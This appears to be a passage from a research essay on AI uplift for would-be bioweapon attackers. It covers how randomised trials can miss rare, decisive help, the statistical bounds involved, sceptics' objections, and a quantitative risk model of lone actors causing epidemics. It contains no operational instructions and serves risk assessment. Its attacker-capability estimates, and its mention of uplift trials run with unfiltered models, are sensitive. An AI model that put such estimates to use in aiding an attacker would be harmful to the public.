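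These limits make it very unlikely that AI was decisive for a fifth of beginners like these. They don't rule out that it was decisive for one in a thousand, but because the range includes zero, they also don't show that it was decisive for anyone.

### Narrowing the limits

The extreme in which AI reverses everyone's result is hard to believe, since a skilled person would probably do well either way. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, make use of this by assuming a value, or a range of values, for the correlation between a person's success with treatment and without it. The share harmed is then

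p₀(1 − p₁) − ρ√[p₀(1 − p₀)p₁(1 − p₁)]

where ρ is the correlation. The share helped is this figure plus the average effect. For the core tasks, the formula gives the following.

| Assumed correlation | Helped | Harmed | Succeed either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.06 (lowest possible) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0 |
| 0 | 4.9% | 6.2% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.1% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.5% | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| 0.88 (highest possible) | 0 | 1.4% | 5.2% |

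Because success was so rare, assuming only that the correlation isn't negative hardly narrows the range, while assuming a strong positive correlation narrows it a lot. The trial offers some support for a strong correlation, because a statistical model that let volunteers differ in skill predicted the results much better than one that ignored skill. But a trial that gives each person only one condition can't measure the correlation.

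The assumption can also imply that AI made some people fail even when it helped on average. If the correlation for growing cells was no higher than 0.5, at least 5.7% of volunteers would have succeeded without AI but failed with it, even though AI raised the overall success rate by 13.6 percentage points.

Some of this help and harm may be luck. Kallus gives an example in which each person's results with and without treatment are like two separate coin tosses. The average effect is zero, yet a quarter of people count as harmed and another quarter as helped. In a laboratory, a dropped sample could likewise make someone count as helped or harmed. A large share of people helped therefore doesn't prove that AI reliably benefits particular people.

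AI's help to some people does not necessarily add to the danger if it hinders others equally. If AI enabled ten would-be attackers to succeed and misled ten others who would otherwise have succeeded, the number of successful attackers would stay the same. The danger would rise only if the people helped were more dangerous than the people misled, or if the setbacks were temporary. They might well be, since someone with months to work can abandon a chatbot's bad plan and go back to the internet. A trial lasting a few weeks could end before that person recovered and count them as harmed by AI.

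Information about the volunteers can reveal effects that cancel out in the average. *Individualized prescriptive inference in ischaemic stroke* describes two equally sized groups of patients who respond to a treatment in opposite ways. The average effect across both groups tends towards zero whatever the study's power, but researchers can see the opposing effects once they can tell the groups apart. Suppose that half the volunteers have some training, and that AI raises success from 2% to 6% among them and lowers it from 10% to 6% among the rest. Overall, 6% succeed with or without AI, so from the overall results alone, the share helped could be anything from 0 to 6%. The separate results show that AI helped at least 4% of the trained group, and therefore at least 2% of all volunteers. Researchers can only separate groups by traits they recorded.

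### Why rare help needs huge trials

Suppose next that AI hinders nobody and gives decisive help to 1% of people. The chance that a group of 77 contains none of them is 0.99⁷⁷, or 46%.

A study can reliably detect a difference between two groups if the true difference is at least about 2.8 times its standard error, the typical size of the error that chance introduces. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for 80% power. When success is rare and AI doubles the success rate from p to 2p, the difference is p and its standard error is about √(3p/n), where n is the number of people in each group. Setting p equal to 2.8 standard errors gives n ≈ 23.5/p, so halving the starting rate doubles the number of people needed.

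| Success without AI → with AI | People needed per group | Chance that 77 people include nobody AI helps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% → 20% | 200 | Below 0.1% |
| 1% → 2% | 2,300 | 46% |
| 0.1% → 0.2% | 23,500 | 93% |
| 0.01% → 0.02% | 235,000 | 99% |

These figures are for a doubling. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.4%, which matches the trial's estimated risk ratio for a typical task, would take about 11,600 people in each group.

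At the laboratory trial's cost of about $12,400 per volunteer, a trial that could detect a rise from 1% to 2% would cost nearly $60 million. The METR post notes that most of the costs were fixed, so the real figure would be lower, but the larger trial would still need 30 times as many volunteers, each working at a bench for weeks.

A harder task can reduce the number of participants needed. If nobody could succeed without AI and 1% could with it, about 800 people per group would be enough, because a few successes with AI and none without it would be unlikely to occur by chance. But a trial with no successes would be weak reassurance. If none of 77 people with AI succeeded, the true success rate could still be nearly 4%.

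### Comparing the spread of the two groups

Because counting rare successes is so expensive, researchers in other fields have looked for signs of uneven effects in data they already have. Psychiatrists have debated for years whether some patients respond to a drug much more than others. One method uses the variability ratio, usually the standard deviation of outcomes in the treated group divided by that in the control group. If a drug shifts every patient's score by the same amount, the ratio is 1. If it helps some patients a lot and others not at all, one might expect the treated group's scores to be more spread out.

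*Evaluation of Differences in Individual Treatment Response in Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* (Winkelbeiner, Leucht and colleagues, 2019) applied this to 52 trials of antipsychotic drugs with 15,360 patients. The ratio was 0.97 (95% interval 0.95 to 0.99), so outcomes varied slightly less among patients on the drug than among those on placebo. Winkelbeiner and colleagues concluded that it was reasonable to assume the average effect for an individual patient, though they couldn't rule out that some subsets responded differently.

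McCutcheon, Pillinger and colleagues, in *Reappraising the variability of effects of antipsychotic medication in schizophrenia*, showed why that conclusion may not follow. A patient's result on the drug is the result that the patient would have had on placebo plus the drug's own effect. When two quantities are added, the variance of the total depends on how they are correlated:

VR² = 1 + s² + 2ρs

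Here VR is the variability ratio, s is the standard deviation of the drug's effect divided by that of the placebo results, and ρ is the correlation between the drug's effect and the placebo results. If ρ is zero or positive, more variation in the drug's effect means a higher ratio. If patients who would improve anyway gain less from the drug, ρ is negative, and the effects can vary widely even when the ratio is 1 or lower. A negative correlation is plausible because rating scales have a limit, so someone who improves a lot on placebo has little room to improve further.

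Three methods of estimating the correlation gave values of −0.32, −0.39 and −0.62. Using the weakest, McCutcheon and colleagues estimated that the drugs' effects had an average benefit of 8.6 points on a symptom scale, with a standard deviation of 13.5. A quarter of patients would gain at least 17.7 points, and another quarter would do worse than on placebo. One of the methods used patients who switched from placebo to the drug, and withdrawal from earlier medication may have distorted its results. *Understanding variability* notes that McCutcheon's group had previously reported lower variability with the drug, using the same 17,202 patients.

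The reply has its own weakness, because its equation has two solutions when the ratio is below 1 and the correlation is negative. With Winkelbeiner's ratio of 0.97 and a correlation of −0.32, s could be 0.53 or 0.11, and the formula that McCutcheon and colleagues use gives only the larger. The same data therefore fit both a drug whose effects vary widely and one whose effects vary little. Still, a ratio reliably below 1 is a sign that effects differ, because a perfectly uniform effect would give a ratio of exactly 1.

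AI trials would face the same difficulty. Skilled people would do well without AI and may have less to gain from it on an ordinary task, so a negative correlation between performance without AI and gain from AI is likely. A normal ratio would then be no evidence that everyone gained equally.

The ratio is also uninformative for yes-or-no outcomes, because the success rate alone fixes the spread. For growing cells, the ratio is 0.93 only because 69% is further from 50% than 55% is. Graded scores can have a milder version of this problem. *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression* criticises earlier analyses for not allowing enough for how the spread of a rating scale changes with its average.

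Small trials can't measure the ratio well either. In two groups of 77, chance alone would produce ratios between about 0.8 and 1.25. If AI raised 1% of people by three standard deviations, a very large gain, and did nothing for the rest, the ratio would be only 1.04. *Understanding variability* suggests treating ratios of 1.2, 2.0 and 2.6 as small, medium and large, but stresses that their meaning depends on the question. For attacks, even a ratio of 1.1 could matter, as the earlier example of a wider normal curve showed. Detecting a ratio that small would take about 860 people in each group.

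### Looking at the top of the distribution

Researchers could also compare the best performers in each group. *Causal Inference* (2025) defines the quantile treatment effect as a quantile of the outcomes with treatment minus the same quantile without it. The effect at the 95th percentile, for example, is the score that only one person in 20 beats with AI, minus the score that only one in 20 beats without it.

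Comparing quantiles with and without AI doesn't show how much any one person gained. Suppose three people would score 40, 60 and 80 without AI, and 80, 60 and 40 respectively with it. Every quantile is unchanged, although one person gained 40 points and another lost 40. Likewise, a gain at the 95th percentile doesn't show that the most able people gained, because different people may now have the top scores. It shows only that more people reach high scores. That is more useful than knowing who gained when estimating how many attackers could succeed, because it doesn't matter who they are.

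A group of 77 has only about four people above the 95th percentile and at most one above the 99th. If AI raised everyone's ability by 0.2 standard deviations, researchers would need about 390 people per group to detect the shift by comparing average scores, and about 2,600 per group to detect it by counting people more than two standard deviations above the average. However, the average alone doesn't show what happens at the top of the ability range.

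### Testing subgroups

Medical researchers often ask whether a treatment works better for some kinds of patient than others. They estimate the conditional average treatment effect, which is the average effect among people who share some trait. Comparing subgroups takes many more people than measuring the overall effect. If researchers split a trial into two equal subgroups, the standard error is 1.4 times that of the overall effect for each subgroup's effect, and twice as large for the difference between them. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many people, and detecting a difference half that size takes sixteen times as many.

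The subgroup tests by Hong and colleagues were small. Only 127 volunteers took the reasoning test, and they took it at the end of the study, so it could not describe all the volunteers as they were before the trial. Searching through many subgroups also raises the risk of false positives, as testing several tasks does.

A subgroup result is still an average. Wu and colleagues describe a drug that helps 80% of one group and harms the other 20%. In a second group, it helps 60% and has no effect on the rest. If help counts as +1 and harm as −1, the average effect is 0.6 in both groups. Likewise, finding that graduate students gain more on average than undergraduates would not show whether a few graduate students gained decisively or all of them gained a little.

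People also sometimes mistake variation in results for variation in effects. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* says that talk of "responders" and "non-responders" is mostly based on faith, because studies have usually shown only that outcomes differ between patients. Some volunteers did far better than others both with and without AI.

### Models that allow for individual differences

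As Hong and colleagues describe it, the model behind the estimate of 1.42 let AI's effect vary between people only with their skill. The estimate therefore assumes that nobody has a special aptitude for using AI, so it can't be evidence for that.

Researchers could add such a term, but they would have little data to estimate it. Each volunteer attempted at most five tasks, all with AI or all without it. If someone in the AI group did well on every task, researchers couldn't tell whether that person was already skilled or was unusually good at using AI. They could only test whether people in the AI group differed from one another more than people in the control group did, which is the same comparison of spreads, with the same ambiguity. The estimated size of any rare, large benefit would then depend mostly on the curve they chose for the individual effects. A normal curve would make very large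 benefits look rare even if they were common.

### Using partial progress

Scores for partial progress avoid some of these problems because they also record how far people got before failing. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) derives limits on the share of people who do better with a treatment when an outcome has up to eight ordered levels. Hong and colleagues used eight levels for DNA assembly, from never starting to full success. Applied to those scores, the limits would give the minimum number of volunteers who got further with AI than they would have without it, and not only how many more finished.

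Scores for partial progress can mislead about whether AI helps people finish a task. The statistical model that Hong and colleagues used assumes that AI multiplies the odds of passing every step by the same factor. Many people reach the early steps and few reach the late ones, so the early steps largely determine the estimate. For every task, the first step was the volunteer reporting that they had started. If AI mainly encourages people to begin, the model will also estimate that it helps them finish. In DNA assembly, the AI group's lead disappeared at the last step, which doesn't fit the assumption.

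Extending the estimate to a step that almost nobody reaches would also mean assuming a logistic tail, which the trial did not test.

### Better designs

The most direct remedy is to recruit people who are already close to succeeding. Suppose researchers could find such people, and 20% of them would complete a task without AI and 50% with it. About 40 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference, fewer than took part in 2025. If the same people made up 1% of a general sample, thousands of volunteers might not be enough to detect it.

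People who narrowly fail are hard to find. In the control group's attempts at DNA assembly, 18 of 76 people reached the late milestone and 14 finished, so only four stopped between the two. In the AI group, 22 reached the milestone and 12 finished, so ten stopped there. Researchers could use a harmless task to screen more people, then randomly give AI to half of those who narrowly fail. They would need a control group because some people who narrowly fail once would succeed on another try without help. The result would apply to people close to the threshold for that task, but people close to the threshold for an attack may need something different.

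Measuring the same person more than once would show who benefits. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* explains that ordinary trials, in which each person generally receives one condition, can't easily separate a person's true response from their natural variation. In a crossover trial, each person works with and without the treatment, in random order. The problem for laboratory skills is that someone who has grown cells with AI's help can't go back to being a beginner. Researchers could instead give each person several different tasks of similar difficulty and randomly choose which ones to allow AI for.

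One task with AI and one without would not be enough, because a person with a 50% chance of success either way would succeed with AI and fail without it a quarter of the time. Even with ten tasks in each condition, chance would typically shift that person's measured benefit by about 22 percentage points. Such a trial could identify people who gain enormously but not those who gain moderately. It is practical for written problems that take an hour, but much less so for bench work that takes weeks.

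Longer trials would show whether getting further leads to success. In a trial that lasted about eight weeks, half the AI group had grown cells by day 31 and half the control group by day 45. Volunteers had only about three weeks for the RNA measurement, because the researchers released that task late. With six months, the control group might catch up, which would mean that AI saves time without making anyone newly capable. Or the gap might widen as people with AI got past obstacles that stopped the others. Hong and colleagues suggest longer trials partly because more successes would increase statistical power. But more volunteers would probably drop out. The METR post suggests that researchers who need constant evidence could run a continuous trial that recruits new people as each model comes out.

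Researchers who care about the tail should also say in advance which part of it they will measure. They could register several cut-offs, such as the scores that 10%, 5% and 2% of the control group reach, and predict how AI's effect will change from one to the next. If the ratio of successes with AI to successes without it rose steadily with difficulty, that would support the idea that a small average understates the effect at the top, while a level or falling ratio would count against it. Otherwise, researchers could look through many cut-offs and report the most alarming or the most reassuring. According to the METR post, registered predictions were a very useful reference point for the 2025 trial.

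That trial also makes the next one easier to plan, because researchers now know roughly how often beginners succeed without AI. The METR post gives the example of newer models raising completion of the core tasks by 15 percentage points. A trial with about 83 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of that size.

Detecting rarer effects would require combining trials. McCutcheon and colleagues could combine 66 trials because psychiatrists rate symptoms on a few standard scales, and scores on one scale can be converted to another. The uplift trials so far have used different tasks, scoring methods and kinds of volunteer, so their results can't yet be combined this way.

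## What do sceptics say about claims of hidden uplift, and what is the reply?

The trials don't rule out that AI gave a few people decisive help, but they don't show that it did. Whether a sceptic's objection succeeds depends on which of three claims it targets. The possibility claim is that the trials have not ruled out a large rise in risk. The factual claim is that AI has already made some people capable of an attack they would otherwise have failed to carry out. The precautionary claim is that such help is likely enough to justify acting before anyone has measured it.

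### Who has the burden of proof?

If an effect is too rare for any trial to detect, trial results will look the same as if there were no effect. Anyone could claim such an effect for any technology, so a sceptic can fairly ask for evidence. The closest published version of this objection is in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a review first circulated in 2024 by researchers at universities, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI companies Cohere and Mistral. Its conclusion opens with Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

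The review requires a sound account of how a model would raise the risk and a robust test of that account. It found the existing accounts often speculative and the tests weak. The studies covered models from 2023 and early 2024 and looked only at gathering information and planning. The earliest did not compare the models with the internet, and the three that did found no gain clearly greater than chance.

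This objection succeeds against the factual claim, because nobody has publicly identified a person whom AI made capable of an attack, or a trial in which it must have made someone capable of a comparable task. The possibility claim still holds, because it is only that the trials cannot rule out such an effect.

But sceptics also need evidence for their own claims. Peppin and colleagues conclude that access to information through current models "does not meaningfully increase the risk" of an attack. Small trials without a significant result can't establish that, and even the largest in their review, OpenAI's, would probably have missed a modest gain. Peppin and colleagues are more careful elsewhere in the review, where they call harm from AI in biology a future risk rather than an immediate threat and say that dismissing the possibility would be irresponsible.

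The counts from the trial by Hong and colleagues give a rough idea of how far a null result should change someone's mind. Four of 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, as did five of 76 without it. The table compares the probability of those counts if AI has no effect with their probability if it helps, using the best-fitting underlying success rate in each case. The last column shows what someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should believe after seeing the counts.

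| If AI really… | The counts are more probable under "no effect" by a factor of | A belief that starts at 50% falls to |
|---|---|---|
| tripled the odds of finishing | 6.1 | 14% |
| doubled the odds of finishing | 2.4 | 30% |
| enabled one more person in 100 to finish and hindered nobody | 1.1 | 47% |

The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a tripling of the odds, modest evidence against a doubling, and almost no evidence against help that is rare but decisive. It also gives no reason to be more confident in such help, so someone who thought it unlikely before the trial should still think so.

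Some of the evidence sceptics want would be hard to collect lawfully. The Hindustan Times reports that making parts of a biological weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. Microsoft researchers who ran a computer-based test of DNA order screening never made the sequences they had designed, because they had been warned that doing so might look like weapons development. According to Transformer, security agencies also restrict some of the information about existing threats. The lack of public proof is therefore weaker evidence against hidden uplift than it would be against a new drug, whose maker could run a trial. Researchers can still test a good deal with harmless stand-ins, so these limits don't justify leaving a claim entirely untested.

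### Could AI be hiding as much harm as help?

An average effect near zero can hide people whom AI misled as well as people it helped. The success rates observed in the 2025 trial are consistent with AI helping no one finish the core tasks, but they imply that it kept at least 1.4% of volunteers from finishing. Hong and colleagues also used one-sided tests, so they never formally tested whether AI made people perform worse.

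Wrong advice can mislead skilled people too. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that people who need advice can't judge it. This applies best to beginners, but biologists also received bad advice in Anthropic's planning trial. According to the Hindustan Times, one evaluator noted that Mythos had suggested steps "which would actually guarantee failure".

The best reply is that when success is rare, AI could help far more people than it could hinder. It can make someone fail only if that person would otherwise have succeeded, which was true of about 7% of volunteers in the trial. Suppose instead that one person in 100,000 could carry out some much harder task without AI. AI could make at most that one person fail, but it could in principle help any of the other 99,999 succeed. If it misled the one capable person and enabled one in 10,000 of the rest to succeed, the number of capable people would rise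 from one to ten.

When few people can succeed without AI, it has more room to raise the number who succeed than to lower it. It may still not raise that number, because nobody may be close enough to success for its advice to matter. The few who can already succeed are also the most dangerous, so if they came to rely on flattering and sometimes mistaken AI advice, the danger might fall by more than their numbers suggest. But they are probably better than beginners at spotting the mistakes, and they could stop using AI.

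The symmetry objection is right that we can't conclude the net effect is probably an increase just because the data allow hidden help. That conclusion needs separate evidence about who gains, such as a trial of people with some training. But the objection doesn't refute the claim that hidden help is possible, since the data allow both hidden help and hidden harm.

### Did researchers pick the encouraging results afterwards?

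People with AI did slightly worse on the main outcome that Hong and colleagues registered in advance. The evidence of a benefit comes mostly from a statistical model that pooled the tasks, a count of the steps people completed, and one task out of five. A sceptic can object that a trial with enough measures will nearly always produce an encouraging result on at least one of them.

The result for the cell-growing task depends heavily on the choice of analysis. The gap narrowly missed statistical significance among all volunteers, but among those who attended nearly every session, chance alone would produce a gap that large only 2.5% of the time. Hong and colleagues defend not adjusting for the number of tasks by arguing that each measures a distinct skill and that an adjustment would be too strict. That is reasonable for a reader who cares about growing cells in particular, but a reader looking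 for any sign of uplift should adjust. Multiplying by four, for the four individual tasks they tested, raises the 2.5% to 10%, and a two-sided test would raise it further to about 20%.

Summaries can make the selection harder to see. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports success rates of 5% and 7%, then says that uplift for the average novice probably lies between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That range matches the interval from the pooled model, which the researchers chose after the trial. The interval calculated directly from the success rates starts at 0.24. A reader of the summary could easily think the trial had ruled out AI making novices much less likely to succeed, when the model's assumptions did so.

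The researchers labelled the pooled analysis as post hoc, published their code, and chose among four models by how well each predicted the data, regardless of how much uplift it showed. They had also registered the milestones for partial progress in advance. The objection is therefore fair against anyone who presents a 1.4-fold uplift as an established finding, but it doesn't show that the researchers hid anything.

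It is also a poor objection to the argument about small averages, which doesn't depend on the average uplift being positive. The worry is that the average is little guide to the effect on people near a high threshold, and that would be just as true if the pooled estimate were 1.0, meaning no average uplift.

Sceptics can read selectively too. Saying that AI had "no significant effect" leaves out the trial's limited ability to detect one. Some sceptics might also reject the estimate of 1.42 because it is post hoc but keep its reassuring upper limit of 2.62, even though both come from the same model. They can avoid this inconsistency by using the registered result, which has the same upper limit.

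Active Site planned a follow-up trial for late 2026, and the researchers could register the pooled analysis before they see any data. If the same model then gave a similar estimate, the objection that the analysis was selected after seeing the results would be much weaker.

### Would the people who succeeded with AI have succeeded anyway?

Stories about people who achieved something with a chatbot rarely include what they would have done without one. Righetti has a point that nobody should dismiss any novice's success in the trial, but five of the nine who finished had no AI. Those five successes are evidence of what beginners can do with the internet, not of uplift.

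The results also suggest that the same sort of person succeeded in both groups. Among volunteers without AI, those who scored one standard deviation higher on the reasoning test had 1.95 times the odds of growing cells successfully. Among those with AI, the figure was 1.84. If AI had made up for a lack of ability, the link between ability and success should have been weaker in the AI group. The intervals are wide (1.11 to 3.44 and 0.94 to 3.62), so the study could have missed a moderate weakening.

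The objection matters most for evidence that doesn't come from trials. In September 2026, the Greek news site Enikos, citing a New York Times analysis, reported that Anthropic had blocked several attempts to use its models by people who may have wanted to turn pathogens into weapons. Some of the requests appeared to come from state laboratories. These reports are evidence that people with a possible motive are trying to use AI, which no trial can show. But staff of a state laboratory are among those most likely to manage without a chatbot, and a blocked request can't show how much an answer would have helped.

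The objection that some people would have succeeded without AI doesn't affect the average uplift measured in a randomised trial, because random assignment puts about the same number of those people in each group. It applies only to claims that particular people needed AI.

AI may also help people who would eventually have succeeded without it, because they might otherwise be caught before they finish. Suppose a secret project runs a 2% risk of discovery each week. It has a 36% chance of lasting 50 weeks undiscovered and a 45% chance of lasting 40. If AI did nothing except shorten the work from 50 weeks to 40, the number of successful projects would rise by more than a fifth, even if everyone involved could have finished without it.

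### Does the trial cap the uplift at about 2.6 times?

Hong and colleagues say that their pooled estimate probably rules out an uplift of more than 2.62 times on a typical task of the kind they studied, and that this gives policy debates a firmer basis than theoretical projections. For a sceptic, this is the most useful number in the trial because it sets a probable upper limit on uplift, at least for beginners using models from mid-2025.

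One reply is that even if the uplift on each task is limited, the uplift across a chain of tasks could be much larger. If AI made success 2.6 times as likely at each of five independent steps, overall success would be about 120 times as likely. That is an extreme case, and the trial provides some evidence against it, since the same model's upper limit for the three core tasks together is only 2.35. The reply is still somewhat persuasive for the parts of an attack that the trial left out.

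A better reply is that the same uplift can have a larger proportional effect on harder tasks. Suppose that 10% of people can do a typical task without AI and 26% can do it with AI, which is 2.6 times as many. On a normal curve, that is a shift of about 0.64 standard deviations. For a task that only one person in 31,600 could do before, the same shift would make about 12 times as many people able to do it, or about 3.2 times as many on a logistic curve. So the limit of 2.6 carries over to a much rarer achievement only roughly, and only under some assumptions about the tail.

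The limit is also only on the average, and a few volunteers could have gained far more. It is good evidence against the claim that models in 2025 made ordinary beginners ten times as likely to succeed at such tasks, but it does little to address the worry about a trained person attempting something much harder.

### Do volunteers tell us about attackers?

Proponents of hidden uplift often reply that paid volunteers are a poor guide to what determined attackers could do. The volunteers worked limited hours, while an attacker might persist for months and learn to question a model well.

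The volunteers also worked in easier conditions than a real attacker would, with a fully equipped laboratory, models without safety filters and nobody trying to catch them. Unlike people outside a trial, the control group couldn't ask others for help, so the trial may overstate how much AI adds to the other resources people have.

An attacker's determination isn't enough to answer the sceptics either, because it would help people without AI as well. Someone who studied for a year would learn a lot from videos and textbooks. The reply holds only if extra time and effort widen the gap between people with AI and people without it, and the trial did not test that. Righetti writes in a post for METR that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effects in the real world. He thinks underestimation is the more important possibility for safety testing, but adds that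 the trial still suggests a lower current risk than most experts had inferred from written tests.

A stronger reply is that the models have improved. Rodriguez and colleagues found in their reanalysis that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled volunteers, and Torres has noticed the same improvement. Peppin and colleagues wrote about still older models, and later trials of written tasks have found significant gains over using the internet, which their review did not find. The evidence they wanted about the rest of the pathway is still missing.

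This reply makes the 2025 result less reassuring about 2026 because the average uplift may have risen since then. It does not support the claim that the 2025 average concealed decisive help. Anyone who uses both arguments should keep them separate, because a new trial of ordinary beginners could test whether the average has risen but would provide little evidence about hidden help.

Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, thinks that chatbots such as Claude have had a fairly limited net effect on present risk, according to Enikos. He expects that this could change as developers improve models built specifically for biology, which learn from genetic data instead of text. Thomas Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argues in the same article that a chatbot already offers a malicious user much more than a search engine, because it can answer unlimited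 follow-up questions and help to fix problems. Both views could be right, since a chatbot can be much better than a search engine and still add little to the danger if finding information was never what held attackers back.

Michael Imperiale objects that producing a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells. This is a reason to think that few people are close to the threshold, and it weakens the factual claim. But he doesn't say that nobody is close, and a small gain could have a large proportional effect when a task is difficult.

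### How much evidence should an extreme harm require?

The last reply is that people shouldn't wait for proof when the harm could be enormous. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and the outbreak it guards against would cause $1 trillion in damage. On expected cost alone, the safeguard is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of the outbreak by at least one in 10,000. No uplift trial could detect so small a change in risk, so requiring a statistically significant trial result first would sometimes rule out worthwhile precautions.

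But the same arithmetic depends on how large the risk was to begin with. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked forecasters how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or in an attack, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less, and another quarter said 1% or more. At 0.3%, the $100 million safeguard pays for itself if it removes a thirtieth of the risk, but at 0.005% it wouldn't pay for itself even if it removed all of it.

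An extreme harm therefore lowers the probability at which precautions make sense, but it does not show that the actual probability is that high. A sceptic can add that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that people have given similar warnings about each new biological technology since the 1980s. She adds that exaggerated threats have led to costly and ineffective programmes, including some of the biosecurity projects that followed the attacks of 2001. Rules based on worst cases can also obstruct useful medical research.

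AI may differ from earlier technologies, so past false alarms don't prove that this one is false. But they are a reason to ask how burdensome each precaution is and whether it can be reversed. The METR post makes a similar distinction between reversible and irreversible model releases. If a company keeps control of a model, it can tighten the safeguards after a worrying trial, so a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't take it back, so the case for gathering evidence before release is much stronger.

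The disagreement also matters less for precautions that would be useful without AI. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the vast majority of things people should do to reduce biological risk have nothing to do with AI. Steph Batalis agreed. The article's example is screening DNA orders, which someone can support without believing that hidden uplift exists.

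### What would change people's minds?

Sceptics have mostly asked for evidence about more of the pathway to an attack. Peppin and colleagues want analyses that follow a threat from the first idea to physical harm, and trials with clear control groups and realistic conditions. They also want researchers to focus more on models trained for biology than on general chatbots. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls for studies of scientists using AI in real experiments, to see what they manage to do, where they get stuck and how they solve the problem. She suggests that the US National Academies of Sciences or the National Institutes of Health could organise this work. Such studies would show whether help at one stage carries over to the next, but they would reveal little about amateurs working in secret.

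These demands are reasonable for the factual claim, but a complete demonstration would be close to an attack. Sceptics would therefore have to give considerable weight to evidence that partly trained people could complete a realistic, harmless sequence of steps with AI but not without it.

The METR post gives a rise of 15 percentage points in a future trial as an example of a result with clear implications for policy. According to a summary of Richard Moulange's interview, *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, he thinks the real danger lies with "mid-tier actors", and that tests have concentrated on novices partly because undergraduates are cheap and plentiful. Another null result among beginners would presumably matter little to him, so he should tell sceptics what result among trained people would reassure him.

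Forecasters provide the only direct evidence of how people react to such results. Parry and colleagues surveyed superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before the 2025 results were known, and surveyed 65 of them again afterwards. After learning that AI had produced no clear benefit, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, so the trial may not explain every change.

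The forecasters also said how their estimates would change if the trial were repeated with newer models. Their median estimate of outbreak risk would be 0.7% if a quarter of the people with AI finished the core tasks and only 5% of those without it did, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. Most of them evidently thought that success among ordinary beginners was relevant to the danger, but that a fivefold rise in it would only about double the risk.

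## How large is the rise in risk when the parts are combined?

Whether a small uplift matters depends on how much it adds to expected harm, which has three parts:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × average harm of a success

Modest increases compound because the parts multiply. If AI led to 20% more attempts, made each one 40% more likely to succeed and raised the average harm by 10%, expected harm would rise by 85%. An uplift trial gives information only about the chance of success, and usually about only some of the steps that success requires.

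### Righetti's estimate

Righetti's 2025 report for GovAI, a non-profit that studies advanced AI, is one of the few public attempts to fill in the equation. It covers only the threat of up to five people, acting alone, making and releasing a known virus that causes an epidemic and kills more than 10,000 people. It leaves out states, larger groups and biological agents that don't spread from person to person, so Righetti regards his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk.

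He splits the equation into six inputs and estimates the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with science or engineering degrees, and everyone else. The table gives his central estimates for the first two groups, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Input | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | US degree statistics, scaled up to the world |
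| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | Expert opinion and forecasts |
| Would also get past the practical obstacles | 65% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | Past plots, heists and forecasts |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | Past plots and other rare violence |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% (10–40%) | 20% (10–40%) | Private conversations with experts |
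| Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | Natural pandemics |

Estimates of the chance of laboratory success conflict. An earlier panel of 12 experts put it at 55% to 75% for highly skilled people and 0 to 5% for novices, while forecasters' answers implied about 11% for biologists with doctorates and 1% for graduates. Righetti chose 20% and 1%.

Those figures also depend on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates from past terrorist plots and a survey that the number still trying roughly halves each time the time spent doubles, so only about 8% of those who put in a month would put in a year. The forecasters gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Combined with the drop-out rate, their answers imply that 85% of successes would come from people who persist for at least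 six months. Righetti concludes that AI would have to make novices much faster to raise the overall success rate by a lot, because most would give up before they could succeed. An eight-week trial can show whether people work faster, but not how many would have kept trying.

For the practical obstacles, he looked at how often people succeed at other difficult crimes. Only five of 23 sophisticated heists failed, whereas only two of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War injured their target. He then raised his estimate for the less trained groups, because anyone who had managed the laboratory work would probably be unusually capable. (His summary tables label these percentages as the share "caught or stopped", but he uses them as the share who get through.)

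Motive is the hardest input to estimate. Past plots by people who might have chosen a contagious agent suggest about 0.01 attempts per million people a year, and the rate of attacks on American presidents suggests about 0.1. Forecasters gave much higher figures for biologists, but Righetti thought some of these unreasonable and gave more weight to the historical comparisons.

With these inputs, he estimates that about 89,000 people could carry out such an attack today and that the chance of a resulting epidemic is 0.15% a year, with a range of 0.02% to 1.4%. The expected toll is about 2,000 deaths a year, with a range of 146 to 35,000.

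### What a ten-point uplift would do

Righetti then asks what would follow if a randomised trial found that AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a flu virus within three months. He also supposes that AI could help them write an attack plan that judges would score 7 out of 9. The internet-only teams in RAND's exercise averaged about 3.5.

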